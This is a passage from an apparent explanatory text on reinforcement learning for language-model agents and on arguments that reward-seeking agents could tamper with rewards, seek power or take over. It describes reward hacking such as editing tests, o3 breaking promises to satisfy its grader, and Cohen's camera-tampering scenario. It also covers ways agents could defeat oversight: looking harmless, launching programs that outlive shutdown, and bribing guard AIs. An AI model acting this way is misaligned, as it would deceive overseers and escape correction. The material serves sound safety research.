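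An agent's steps also have lasting effects. A command run on a computer may change what every later step has to work with, whereas an answer to a maths question leaves the question unchanged. Training can therefore reinforce preparation, such as installing a tool at step 2 that helps at step 30. It would also reinforce editing the test file at step 2 if that raised the reward.

### A training run for a language-model agent

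Earlier training by reward relied largely on human preferences. Developers trained a second model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and used its score as the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shift towards verifiable rewards, for tasks such as mathematics and coding where a program can check the result. These rewards became central to systems like OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

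*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an open-source agent for programming and similar work, built on a language model called Qwen3-MoE. One round of reinforcement learning goes as follows:

1. The system starts a task inside a sandbox, an isolated software environment. Each task comes with written instructions, commands for building and testing the software, and tests that check the result.
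2. ROME writes text that the system interprets as actions, such as running a command or editing a file. The environment returns what happened, and the exchange continues for many turns.
3. The system scores the whole record of actions and observations with a single number.
4. The training program uses the records and scores to update ROME's weights, and the updated model begins the next round.

The interaction in step 2 typically uses about 70 per cent of the computing resources in this kind of training. ROME's developers assigned credit from the reward to chunks of interaction that belong together, instead of to each token (a word or part of a word), which they found more stable on long tasks.

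What the agent learns depends in large part on the tests that determine its reward. ROME's developers warn that a brittle test can reward a flawed solution, and that the agent then learns to exploit weaknesses in the evaluator instead of solving the task. They had other models look for tests that a wrong solution could pass, and people inspected a sample of the records. The removed complaint form is a small example of the same problem, but a training run like ROME's needs checks on thousands of rewards, too many for a person to read carefully.

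ROME had also learned to act before this stage began. Its developers first trained it to imitate records of other models using tools and writing software. Tests had helped select the successful records, so the effects of actions had influenced ROME's weights before it received any reward. In current practice, imitation is partly responsible for turning a predictor into an agent, a change that the conversion argument attributes to the reward.

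Many developers update the model with a policy-gradient method called GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation, as *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. If two attempts in eight succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task.

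### New abilities or better selection

If a model learns nothing from a task it never solves, reward may only strengthen abilities the base model already has. The penalised solution also suggests this, because it multiplies the base model's probabilities, so a probability of zero would stay at zero. In October 2026, researchers still disagreed about whether reward adds abilities or selects among existing ones.

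Much of the dispute concerns pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Yue and colleagues (2025) reported that base models catch up with their reward-trained versions when both get many attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as evidence for selection.

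Given many attempts, a base model can even overtake the trained model. In a made-up case with two problems, the base model solves one 30 per cent of the time and the other 2 per cent of the time. Training changes these rates to 90 per cent and zero, which raises average success on one attempt from 16 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only one.

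*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes this limit to the lack of a reward signal on problems the model fails to solve, and proposes a training curriculum to overcome it. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary training by reward can already produce new abilities by making single steps more reliable. If a problem needs five steps and the model gets each right 30 per cent of the time, it solves the problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24 per cent. If its success rate on each step rises to 70 per cent, it solves the problem about 17 per cent of the time.

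Researchers invented algebraic systems that no model could have read about. They used reward to train models on single operations only, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. Success rates on the longer problems closely followed the product of the success rates on the separate steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Training improved the models' average performance but made them worse at some problems.

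Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts one allows. Wang and colleagues treat a success rate of 0.24 per cent as effectively zero, but a model with that rate would have about a 27 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 independent attempts, and about a 92 per cent chance in 1,024.

Zhang and colleagues looked at where in a text the improvement from reward training arises. They gave 120 problems from a mathematics competition to a small base model and a version of it trained by reward. The base model solved 10.0 per cent on one attempt and the trained model 19.3 per cent. They then let the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's first choice of token wherever it differed from the base model's. This affected only about 4 per cent of tokens and raised the base model's score to 18.4 per cent.

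Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, was enough to raise its score to 13.2 per cent, so some of the gain is superficial. Keeping that opening but using the base model's own first choices at the later points of disagreement raised the score to only 14.7 per cent. The trained model's later choices mattered more, and the base model would usually not have made them. These results come from one small model on competition mathematics. Each borrowed token also changes everything the base model writes after it, so the borrowed tokens had far more influence than their 4 per cent share of the text suggests.

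Whether reward selects abilities the model already has or adds new ones matters less for an agent than for a mathematician's assistant. Someone who can reliably check answers can ask a base model a maths question a thousand times and keep the correct one, but an agent that sends money or deletes files often can't try again from the same starting point. On a 50-step task, an agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time succeeds about once in 200 attempts, while one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time succeeds in about 60 per cent of attempts. So even if reward only selects, it can turn a task the model almost never completes into one it often completes on the first attempt.

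### What the model learns to pursue

None of this settles whether the trained model has the reward as a goal. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that it generally does not. In the policy gradient, the reward multiplies a change to the weights. It is not an input to the model, and the formula doesn't make the model represent it as a goal. Turner's claim covers methods of this kind, including REINFORCE, but not programs that explicitly search for the highest reward, such as the complaints program or AIXI.

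He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. His main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press reinforces whatever the robot was computing at the time, which was probably about rubbish and bins. The robot may later learn that it could press the button itself, but its training has never reinforced thoughts about the button, so it is not yet inclined to press it. If the robot has come to care about clearing rubbish, it also has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would change what it cares about.

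One objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce agents that aim at reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for the spread of genes and produced people who mostly care about other things. Training that selects for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward.

A well-known experiment, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, credit to Langosco and Shah, shows this happening. An agent in a video game received a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Training could not have separated these two goals from each other, or from a desire for the score itself, as long as the coin stayed where it was:

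| Learned goal | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin on the left | Agent can edit its own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Runs right | Runs left | Gets the coin |
| Run right | Runs right | Runs right | Runs right |
| Raise the score | Runs right | Runs left | Edits the score |

Others think reward is a likely goal. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response to Turner, cites Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. Bengio and colleagues also expected trained agents to keep pursuing reward. Turner's reply to the selection argument shows that this outcome isn't guaranteed, but gives little indication of how likely it is.

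For language models, Turner has since withdrawn part of his case. He had assumed that a system would not have learned about reward early in training, when its goals form. In *2025 era reward hacking*, he acknowledges that language models learn about reward from text before they are trained with it, so training could reinforce reasoning about reward from the start. He still predicts that ordinary training alone will not produce a reward optimiser. He says most reward hacking consists of finding unintended solutions, such as writing the expected test results into a program, and is not evidence that a model values the reward itself.

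*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers changed what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its output. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and another on documents with the two preferences reversed. They then gave both copies a task they could complete only by breaking a promise.

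They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to follow the grader's preferences also rose on average during training, while choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

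The 9 per cent figure seems to count against Turner's argument. In that condition, the late version usually gave up the task to do what it believed the grader rewarded, which resembles his own definition of a reward optimiser. But the result comes from a single environment, and the invented documents may have made honesty more prominent in general. The method also cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for some other purpose.

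The models' written reasoning changed in the same direction. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's research blog, that o3 reasoned more about grading and oversight as this training went on, including on tasks where its reasoning did not get longer overall.

One commenter on Turner's later post writes that models like o3 seem to want to "solve the task", but that they interpret the task as something closer to what the reward measures than to what people intended. This intermediate view fits the evidence better than either extreme. Such a model might tamper with the tests in a coding task without seeking a reward number elsewhere. The premise that a trained system pursues its reward is therefore partly right for some current models.

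A model that does not care about reward could still have a reason to take control of it. In a footnote to Turner's original essay, Quintin Pope remarks that the robot would probably want control of the button so that no one could use it to change the robot's values. If so, even a robot that cared only about rubbish would seek power over its trainer.

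## When pursuit of reward would become an existential danger

A system can pursue a reward without endangering anyone's survival, as the drug-ordering program does when it picks the drug with the highest forecast. There are two arguments that a much more capable system would endanger people's survival. The first is based on how a reward reaches an agent, and the second on how many of the goals an agent might have would make control useful.

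### The box and the camera

The complaints program removed the form because the company had rewarded the wrong thing. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent could be dangerous even if its designers made no such mistake. They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent has to learn how its actions affect the number.

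As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, two hypotheses explain every reward the agent has received so far. The reward could equal the number on the box or the number the camera records. The agent should make the world better if the box hypothesis is right, but control what the camera records if the camera hypothesis is right.

The agent can test its hypotheses about reward by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the hypothesis that it depends on the number on the box. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation could refute the hypothesis that reward depends only on the signal sent to the agent. A long-running agent has good reason to run the test, because it takes a few moments and the result affects every later decision.

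Operators might try to prevent this by telling the agent that some rewards don't count, for instance by pressing a button whenever paper covers the camera. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen replies that the agent could then adopt the slightly longer hypothesis that reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. He leaves open whether many such complications could make the camera hypothesis so unwieldy that an agent would ignore it.

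Putting a sheet of paper in front of a camera is harmless, but an agent's efforts to keep it there could be dangerous. People who noticed the paper would remove it or switch the agent off, so the agent can expect more reward if it first makes sure that they can't. The article in The Conversation adds that asteroids and cosmic rays might damage the camera. The agent could always use more energy to reduce each of these risks a little further. In Cohen's example, an agent with only a one-in-a-million chance of failing to get maximum reward for a million years would still act to reduce that chance to one in ten million. It would use energy that people need to grow food, because its reward includes no penalty for doing so.

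Cohen argues that if the agent overwrote the reward number in its own memory, the change would last only until someone restored the memory or shut the machine down. An agent that counts future reward would therefore still have to keep people away. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats the code that computes the reward as another possible target. It also points out that people can easily see how such tricks raise reward, so there is no principled reason why an advanced learning system could not see this too.

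### Six assumptions

The conclusion depends on six assumptions. In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen estimated how likely each is to fail for a sizeable share of very advanced agents that plan over the long term.

| Assumption | Chance of failure | Share of agents for which it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as people do | 10% | At least 5% |
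| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and knows when learning is worth the cost | 40% | At least 40% |
| 3. It has no strong built-in bias against the camera hypothesis | 25% | At least 35% |
| 4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply | 30% | At least 30% |
| 5. If no theoretical argument rules out a takeover, one is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough choice of actions | 15% | At least 10% |
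| 6. It beats less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win | 5% | At least 1% |

The second row, for example, gives a 40 per cent chance that assumption 2 fails for at least 40 per cent of these agents. Cohen chose the figures to favour survival. After adding every other route to safety he could think of, including laws that ban such agents, he put the chance of survival at no more than 61 per cent. The figures are one researcher's judgement, useful mainly for showing where he thinks his argument is weakest.

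By that measure, assumptions 2, 3 and 4 are the most doubtful. Cohen himself has designed a theoretical agent that violates assumption 2 by being pessimistic about the unfamiliar. Assumption 3 fails for a program that has only played chess, because "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one that includes the Earth, a computer and a memory cell that stores the score. Assumption 4 is doubtful if the agent considers only its next few rewards, because even a short experiment would then take up much of the period it plans for.

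Other critics, such as Turner, reject assumption 1 because they doubt that trained systems form hypotheses about reward at all. Cohen replies that some tasks require such hypotheses. An agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games has to work out what raises the score, and then do it. This reply is convincing for agents that keep learning from rewards as they work, but less so for a language model whose weights no longer change after release, because such a model may receive no reward in use.

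Assumption 5 deserves more suspicion than Cohen gives it. It rests on the idea that a takeover is probably possible unless someone can prove otherwise. People can rarely prove that a feat is impossible, even when nobody will ever manage it. The first four assumptions explain why an agent would tamper with its reward, but an existential danger also requires the last two.

### Counting the goals that favour control

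The second argument doesn't require an agent to care about the reward signal itself. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines the best policy for each of many reward functions in the same environment.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left branch leads to one end state, in which the agent is off. The right branch leads to three end states, in which it keeps running in different ways. The agent stays in whichever end state it picks and maximizes its average reward over unlimited time, so rewards along the way don't affect the result. If the rewards for the four end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest. Three of the four are on the right, so the probability that the best policy is to go right is 3/4.

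The theorem counts the possible assignments of rewards instead of drawing rewards at random. Any four different rewards, such as 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The highest reward is on the left in 6 of these and on the right in 18, so three times as many assignments favour going right. In general, Turner and colleagues prove that if one set of end states contains a relabelled copy of another, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Their result also covers agents that settle into a repeating cycle of states.

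An agent that is switched off usually stays in that one state, while an agent that stays on has many possible futures. Turner and colleagues therefore conclude that policies which maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, a player about to meet a ghost can reach only the "game over" screen by carrying on, but can reach thousands of other outcomes by turning away. Turning away is best under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to Pac-Man's usual score.

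The preference for the right branch depends on the agent's time horizon. If the agent at the fork cared only about the next state, it would compare one state on the left with one on the right. If both rewards were drawn from the same distribution, each state would be better half the time, and the preference would disappear.

Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state by the best result an agent could get from it, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the left branch has a power of 0.5 and the right branch 0.75. But the choice with more power isn't always the best one for most goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the action with less power is the best choice for two-thirds of reward functions. This can happen when a long path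 leads to three possible end states and a short path leads to two of the same three. Usually the best of the three is on the short path, so taking the long one wastes time.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem applies to optimal policies in fully observable environments with a finite number of states. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks are rarely like this and that trained policies are rarely optimal. Later theorems relaxed some of these assumptions. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the result to many non-optimal ways of making decisions, provided that someone could redirect them towards different goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) considered the goals an agent might have learned in training.

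The count also gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, but designers choose rewards on purpose. In the fork example, they could easily give the highest reward to the state where the agent is off. The theorem shows that they would need to choose with some care, but not that they would fail. Thorstad (2024) raises this as one of five objections to such results in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*.

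Thorstad's most important objection is that a tendency to avoid shutdown does not imply a willingness to take over the world. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank to get it, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To establish an existential danger, a theorem would have to show that AI systems want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Turner and colleagues do not claim to have shown this. They conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but say that they lack a formal understanding of when seeking power takes power away from others.

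An earlier model, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2015), deals with other agents more directly. It divides the universe into regions and gives the agent preferences about some of them. The agent strips resources from any region it is indifferent to, whenever those resources would be more useful to it elsewhere than the resources it uses to collect them. Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising, and compares it to how he grinds up coffee beans every morning because he has no particular concern for them. He thinks the result matters only if there is reason to expect designers to build an agent that gives little weight to the region humans occupy.

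Cohen's argument supplies a possible reason. The designers of the magic box gave all the weight to human welfare, yet the agent still ended up maximising a number on a sheet of paper. Each argument partly makes up for a limitation of the other. The theorem applies even if the agent doesn't pursue the reward signal, but it shows little about rewards that people have chosen carefully. The box argument covers those rewards, but only for an agent that considers where its reward comes from.

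### When an attempt at control pays

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what has to be true before control becomes the best way to earn reward. An agent earns a reward of 1 at every step by doing its job. At each step there is a probability *h* that people interrupt it for good. With discount factor γ, its expected return from honest work is:

1 / (1 − γ(1 − *h*))

Alternatively, the agent can spend *k* steps preparing to take control, and earn nothing while it does so. It succeeds with probability *p*, after which it earns 1 at every step and nobody can interrupt it. If it fails, people shut it down and it earns nothing more. The expected return from the attempt is:

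*p* × γ^*k* / (1 − γ)

Suppose that people interrupt the agent with a probability of 1 per cent at each step, and that preparation takes 20 steps.

| Discount factor γ | Chance of success at which the attempt pays |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | None, even certain success is not enough |
| 0.99 | Above about 61% |
| 0.999 | Above about 9% |

An agent with a short horizon does its job because the reward from taking control would come too late, but an agent with a long horizon tries to take control even when it is quite unlikely to succeed. If honest work earned only half of the available reward and control would bring all of it, the chance of success needed to justify an attempt would also halve. If nobody ever interrupted the agent and honest work already earned the maximum, the agent would gain nothing by taking control, whatever its horizon.

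Oversight therefore has two opposing effects. People who monitor an agent closely lower its chance of success, *p*, which makes an attempt less attractive. They may also raise the chance of interrupting it, *h*, which makes gaining control more valuable to the agent. At γ = 0.999, the required chance of success rises from 9 to about 51 per cent if people interrupt the agent a tenth as often. This does not justify weak oversight, because the same people stop the attempts that fail. But it means a threat to switch an agent off deters it only if the agent expects people to be able to carry it out.

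The calculation also assumes that taking control is among the options the agent compares. It can't be if the agent has no forecasts about people or no actions that affect them. This gives six conditions for an existential danger:

1. The agent's forecasts cover people and institutions.
2. Its actions can reach them.
3. It counts reward over a long horizon.
4. Control can raise that reward or protect it.
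5. The agent is able enough to prevail against people who resist.
6. People fail to correct it in time.

The first four make an attempt at control attractive, or at least possible, and the last two determine whether it succeeds on a scale that threatens humanity. Cohen sets the threshold for ability very high. In his essay, he considers an AI dangerously advanced if it can withstand attempts to destroy it even with conventional weapons, which would require taking over the infrastructure that people could use against it. He doesn't expect an AI of merely human ability to be an existential risk, except by helping to create a more advanced one.

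### The conditions applied to four systems

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, is a useful test of the conversion argument because it meets most of the argument's conditions. It has forecasts, a reward for winning, and a search that picks its moves. It also plays better than any person.

| Condition | Pocket calculator | AlphaGo | Short-task assistant | Long-running agent with internet access |
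|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts cover people and institutions | No | No, only Go positions | Yes, to some extent | Yes |
| Actions reach them | No | No, only legal moves | Partly, mostly through its user | Yes |
| Reward over a long horizon | It has no reward | Only to the end of the game | Only to the end of the task | Yes, if its reward covers months of work |
| Control can raise or protect reward | No | Not in any way its model includes | Slightly, for instance by editing a test | Yes, if it can influence what determines the reward |
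| Able to prevail against people | No | Only at Go | No | Not on present evidence |
| Correction fails | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on its ability and its overseers |

The calculator meets none of the conditions, and adding a reward would not help it meet the others. AlphaGo has a reward but still fails most of them. Its model includes only the board, not the computer that records its wins, which a person could break into to award it a million wins. Cohen told Hear This Idea that programs like AlphaGo are closer to optimal control, in which the designers give the system a model of its world, than to reinforcement learning in an unknown environment. He found it hard to see how a chess-playing agent could even test whether its reward had another source, since it would have to send a message to the people watching by moving its pawns.

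AlphaGo therefore shows that a reward and great ability are not enough to make an AI dangerous, because a reward that concerns only the board gives it no reason to plan about the world. Systems restricted in this way can be useful outside games, too. Cohen's essay mentions AlphaTensor, which searched a small mathematical space for faster ways to multiply matrices and found results that people can use. However, he expects few developers of very advanced agents to restrict them to such small worlds. People currently have to identify problems that are useful to solve in isolation, and a more capable agent that understood the real world could do that too.

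A short-task assistant, such as a chatbot that helps someone fix a spreadsheet, is a less obvious case. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about people and companies, so it may predict their behavior quite well. It is safer than the long-running agent mainly because its reward ends with the task. It may still hack that reward by, say, deleting a failing test, but taking over a country would take too long to increase it.

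That protection depends on the planning horizon staying short. Developers who run the assistant in a loop, passing notes from each task to the next, may create a program that plans much further ahead than the assistant does in any single task. A model trained on short tasks could also have learned a goal that extends beyond them.

Suppose a company rewards a long-running agent for its profits over a year and lets it use email, payment accounts and rented computers. The agent can forecast how managers, customers and regulators will react, and it can influence them all. It would earn more if nobody could cancel the project or revise the accounts. The first four conditions may all hold, each because of something the company would consider useful. Whether the agent is an existential danger then depends on how capable it is and whether people can correct it, and the main dispute is about these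 two questions.

### Whether people could correct such an agent

In his essay, Cohen doubts that the most obvious forms of correction would work. A person could approve each action before the agent takes it, but an agent that needs to avoid suspicion would already be choosing actions that look harmless. Designers could build an agent that plans as if no one will ever press its off-switch, so it has no reason to protect the switch. But before anyone pressed it, the agent might have started another program to secure its reward, and that program would keep running after the agent was shut off.

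A company could also use other AI systems as guards. Cohen expects guards that pursue their own rewards to fail, because the more advanced agent could offer to secure those rewards too, and the guards would have no reason to refuse. But this argument applies only to guards that meet the same conditions as the agent they watch. A guard that receives its entire reward within a minute of spotting a suspicious payment would gain little from an offer of maximum reward forever, and a classifier scored only on accuracy would gain nothing.

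All of these replies assume an agent much more able than the people overseeing it. They are much less convincing about the first agent that is good enough to try tampering but not good enough to succeed. Such an agent would presumably misjudge someone or leave traces, and people would learn from it. Cohen answers that weaker agents would not try, because visible tampering would get them switched off. This requires them to judge their own chances well, and weaker agents are likely to lack that skill. The incidents in *What happened when language models were rewarded for acting* partly test this point.

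### The sceptics

Katja Grace, who studies forecasts about AI, collected objections in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). One is that "goal-directed" can mean many things, and a system may be useful because it often acts towards some end without being the consistent maximiser that the arguments about control describe. Another is that perhaps few goals would make a takeover worthwhile in practice, because an attempt is difficult and risky, and ordinary methods often work well enough. In the calculation above, *p* may be low and the reward from honest work may be high.

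This is a strong objection to the claim that almost any goal leads to a takeover attempt, but it is weaker when no amount of reward is enough for the agent. Cohen's agent keeps working to reduce its odds of failure from one in a million to one in ten million because it values nothing else, while a person with the same opportunity would have other things to do. The strength of the objection therefore depends on whether developers train systems that are satisfied with good results or systems that always gain from better ones.

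Grace also argues that the case for danger would imply that corporations should have wiped out humanity, since they can do more than any individual and often pursue profit at the public's expense. The comparison shows that misaligned goals and superhuman ability are not enough for a catastrophe. But corporations depend on employees who can refuse orders, customers who can leave, and governments that can imprison their directors. An agent that depended on people in these ways would be much safer than one that could replace them.

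In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can limit an AI's power, meaning its ability to change its environment, even if its intelligence keeps growing. Organisations adopt new technology slowly, and they would normally want a system to work reliably on less important tasks before giving it control over anything consequential. A system that misread its instructions badly enough to cause a catastrophe should fail at those earlier tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour ordinary safeguards such as audits, monitoring and restricted access, which don't depend on giving an AI the right goals.

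This argument challenges the conditions about access, ability and correction, and it explains why a capable model in a laboratory is not yet a threat to humanity. One reply is that an agent with a long horizon has a reason to pass the tests. If behaving well in small tasks leads to better access later, a reliable agent and a patient, dangerous one would both produce a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards would still work against an agent that lacks the patience or skill to hide. The safeguards also depend on organisations being cautious about access, and competition may make them less cautious (see *Whether developers would leave the reward out*).

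### Byrnes's case for danger by default

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that would work like a human brain, disagrees with the sceptics. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) and related essays, he argues that any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that chooses its actions by reinforcement learning or planning will be dangerous unless someone finds a way to prevent it. In his view, if such a system doesn't value people for their own sake, it will treat them only as means or obstacles, and will deceive or harm them whenever that serves its goals better.

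Humans are the obvious counterexample, since they plan and learn from reward but mostly don't treat each other this way. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, which make people care about others and about what others think of them. He thinks nobody knows how to write a reward function that would do the same for an AI. Cohen also appeals to innate drives, but to explain why people don't spend their lives chasing pleasure signals in the brain.

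Byrnes doesn't think the relatively good behaviour of language models is strong evidence against his view. He thinks they got most of their abilities by imitating human text, and so picked up human habits along with human knowledge. A system that got its abilities mainly from reward or planning would not have those habits. AlphaGo also fits his view. It was trained only to win, which is harmless because moves on a Go board can't hurt anyone.

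This answers Thorstad's point about moral understanding. A planner that can reproduce human moral judgements will better predict which actions people would condemn. That knowledge can help it avoid being caught, but it affects the planner's aims only if training has given moral considerations some weight. Thorstad asked for an argument that advanced systems would lack moral motivation, and Byrnes offers one, at least for systems trained mainly by reward.

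However, Byrnes's argument depends heavily on the system being an artificial general intelligence. Anything that can do whatever people do can already forecast how institutions will behave and can probably influence them to some extent, and his argument adds a motive. It doesn't by itself show that the system would plan far ahead, since a planner could be ruthless about only the next ten minutes. A ruthless planner that people can still switch off is a serious problem but not an existential one. Byrnes also has to assume that reward will eventually shape these systems more than imitation does. That is uncertain for today's language models, because developers often penalise them for moving away from the base model.

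## Whether staying close to the base model limits the danger

The KL penalty seems to offer some protection against such an agent. A base model imitates people. If those people would never do a particular catastrophic thing, whatever their other faults, then a trained model that stays close to the base model should rarely do it either.

Staying close to the base model rules out an action completely when the base model gives it a probability of exactly zero. Any policy that takes the action then has an infinite divergence from the base model, which exceeds any finite limit. When an action is merely unlikely, the protection depends on its probability under the base model and the size of the limit. Divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and making an action certain requires ln(1/*p*) nats if the base model gives it probability *p*. That is 4.6 nats for a one-in-a-hundred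 action and about 10 nats for a one-in-22,000 action. A limit of 10 nats even allows a policy to raise a one-in-a-trillion action to a probability of about 39 per cent.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a careful imitator will give a meaningful probability to many actions that the people it imitates would never take. An agent trained by reward can then exploit those probabilities.

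### Why closeness to an imitator is not closeness to people

Their simplest example works like a coin. Suppose the trusted people act like a coin that never lands tails. An imitator that has seen only heads can't rule out tails, so it gives tails a probability of 1 per cent. The imitation is very good, since the divergence of the people from the imitator is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator, but its divergence from the people is infinite, because it lands tails one time in a hundred and they never do.

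The complaints example has the same structure if no employee would ever remove the complaint form and the base model gives removal a 1 per cent probability only because it is uncertain about how employees behave. At β = 0.1, the best policy removes the form 42 per cent of the time. Its KL divergence from the base model is only about 1.4 nats, but its divergence from the employees' actual behaviour is infinite.

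More data about the employees would reduce the imitator's uncertainty on ordinary days, but the paper's main theorem concerns situations the data does not cover.

### The theorem

The theorem assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator, ξ, that uses AIXI's prediction method, which gives shorter programs more weight. Its data includes the actions of trusted people, so ξ also predicts what they would do next.

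Suppose that an event *E* happens for the first time. For any target *v* below the best achievable expected reward, there is a policy π that earns more than *v* and satisfies:

*D*(π, ξ) < [*d* + *K*(*U*) + *K*(*E*) + *K*(*v*ξ(*x*))] / ln 2

- *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes or recognises something.
- *U* is the function that scores a whole history, for instance by adding up the rewards in it.
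- *x* is the history so far, and ξ(*x*) is the probability that the imitator gave it.
- *d* is a small constant for the code of a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements.

A policy can earn nearly the maximum reward while its distance from the imitator stays below a bound that depends mainly on how simple the reward and the event are. A very short program can add up rewards. The last term is harder to interpret, but *v* can be any number below the maximum, so one can choose it to make the product simple, perhaps giving up some reward. The formula does not include the amount of training data or the number of steps still to come.

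The proof modifies the programs that ξ already considers:

1. Take any program that predicts the people's behaviour. Write a second version that makes the same predictions until *E* happens, and from then on predicts the actions of a reward-maximising planner.
2. The second version is longer by at most Δ bits, where Δ is the sum in the square brackets. It therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. If Δ were 20, that would be about a millionth.
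3. Until *E* happens, both versions make identical predictions, so no amount of data can favour the original.
4. When *E* happens, the modified programs together still hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the planner gives it.
5. The divergence of the planner from the imitator is then at most Δ × ln 2. This is tighter than the limit in the theorem, and it means that each bit costs at most 0.69 nats.

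An agent can imitate the base model, using none of its allowed divergence, until something new happens, and then switch to maximising reward. If the only way to get near-maximal reward permanently is to take control of the reward's source, the allowed divergence can permit a takeover that none of the people the base model imitates would ever attempt.

A longer record of human behaviour leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but their number falls extremely slowly. A clock reaching a number for the first time is always a new event, and describing that number takes roughly 20 bits after a million steps and 40 after a trillion. A million times more data therefore adds only about 20 bits, or 14 nats, to the penalty for using this event as a trigger.

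The paper's second, stronger proposition is that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, because some enormous numbers, such as ten to the power of ten billion, have very short descriptions. But moments that late may lie far beyond any agent's working life, so the ordinary clock is a better guide in practice. Cohen and colleagues also point to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

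Measuring distance from the base model differently would not obviously help. Cohen and colleagues show that a limit on total variation distance, another common measure, works worse than a limit on KL divergence. Under such a total variation limit, only the actions that maximise reward become more likely, even if the base model imitates people perfectly.

### A teacher who learns to say nothing

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, the researchers trained an agent on top of the base model Mixtral-8x7B. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral model wrote the student's. A separate model rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. The conversation ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

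The researchers first tried the usual method, a fixed penalty for each token's divergence from the base model. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter, but a penalty large enough to prevent this also stopped the agent from learning. They therefore gave the agent a fixed divergence budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then gave empty replies too, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5 each. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more empty replies and so increased its reward. It used much of its budget early on, because once both sides had been silent for a few turns, the base model also predicted more silence. A budget of 10 nats was not enough to guarantee silence, but the agent used almost all of it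 to move towards silence.

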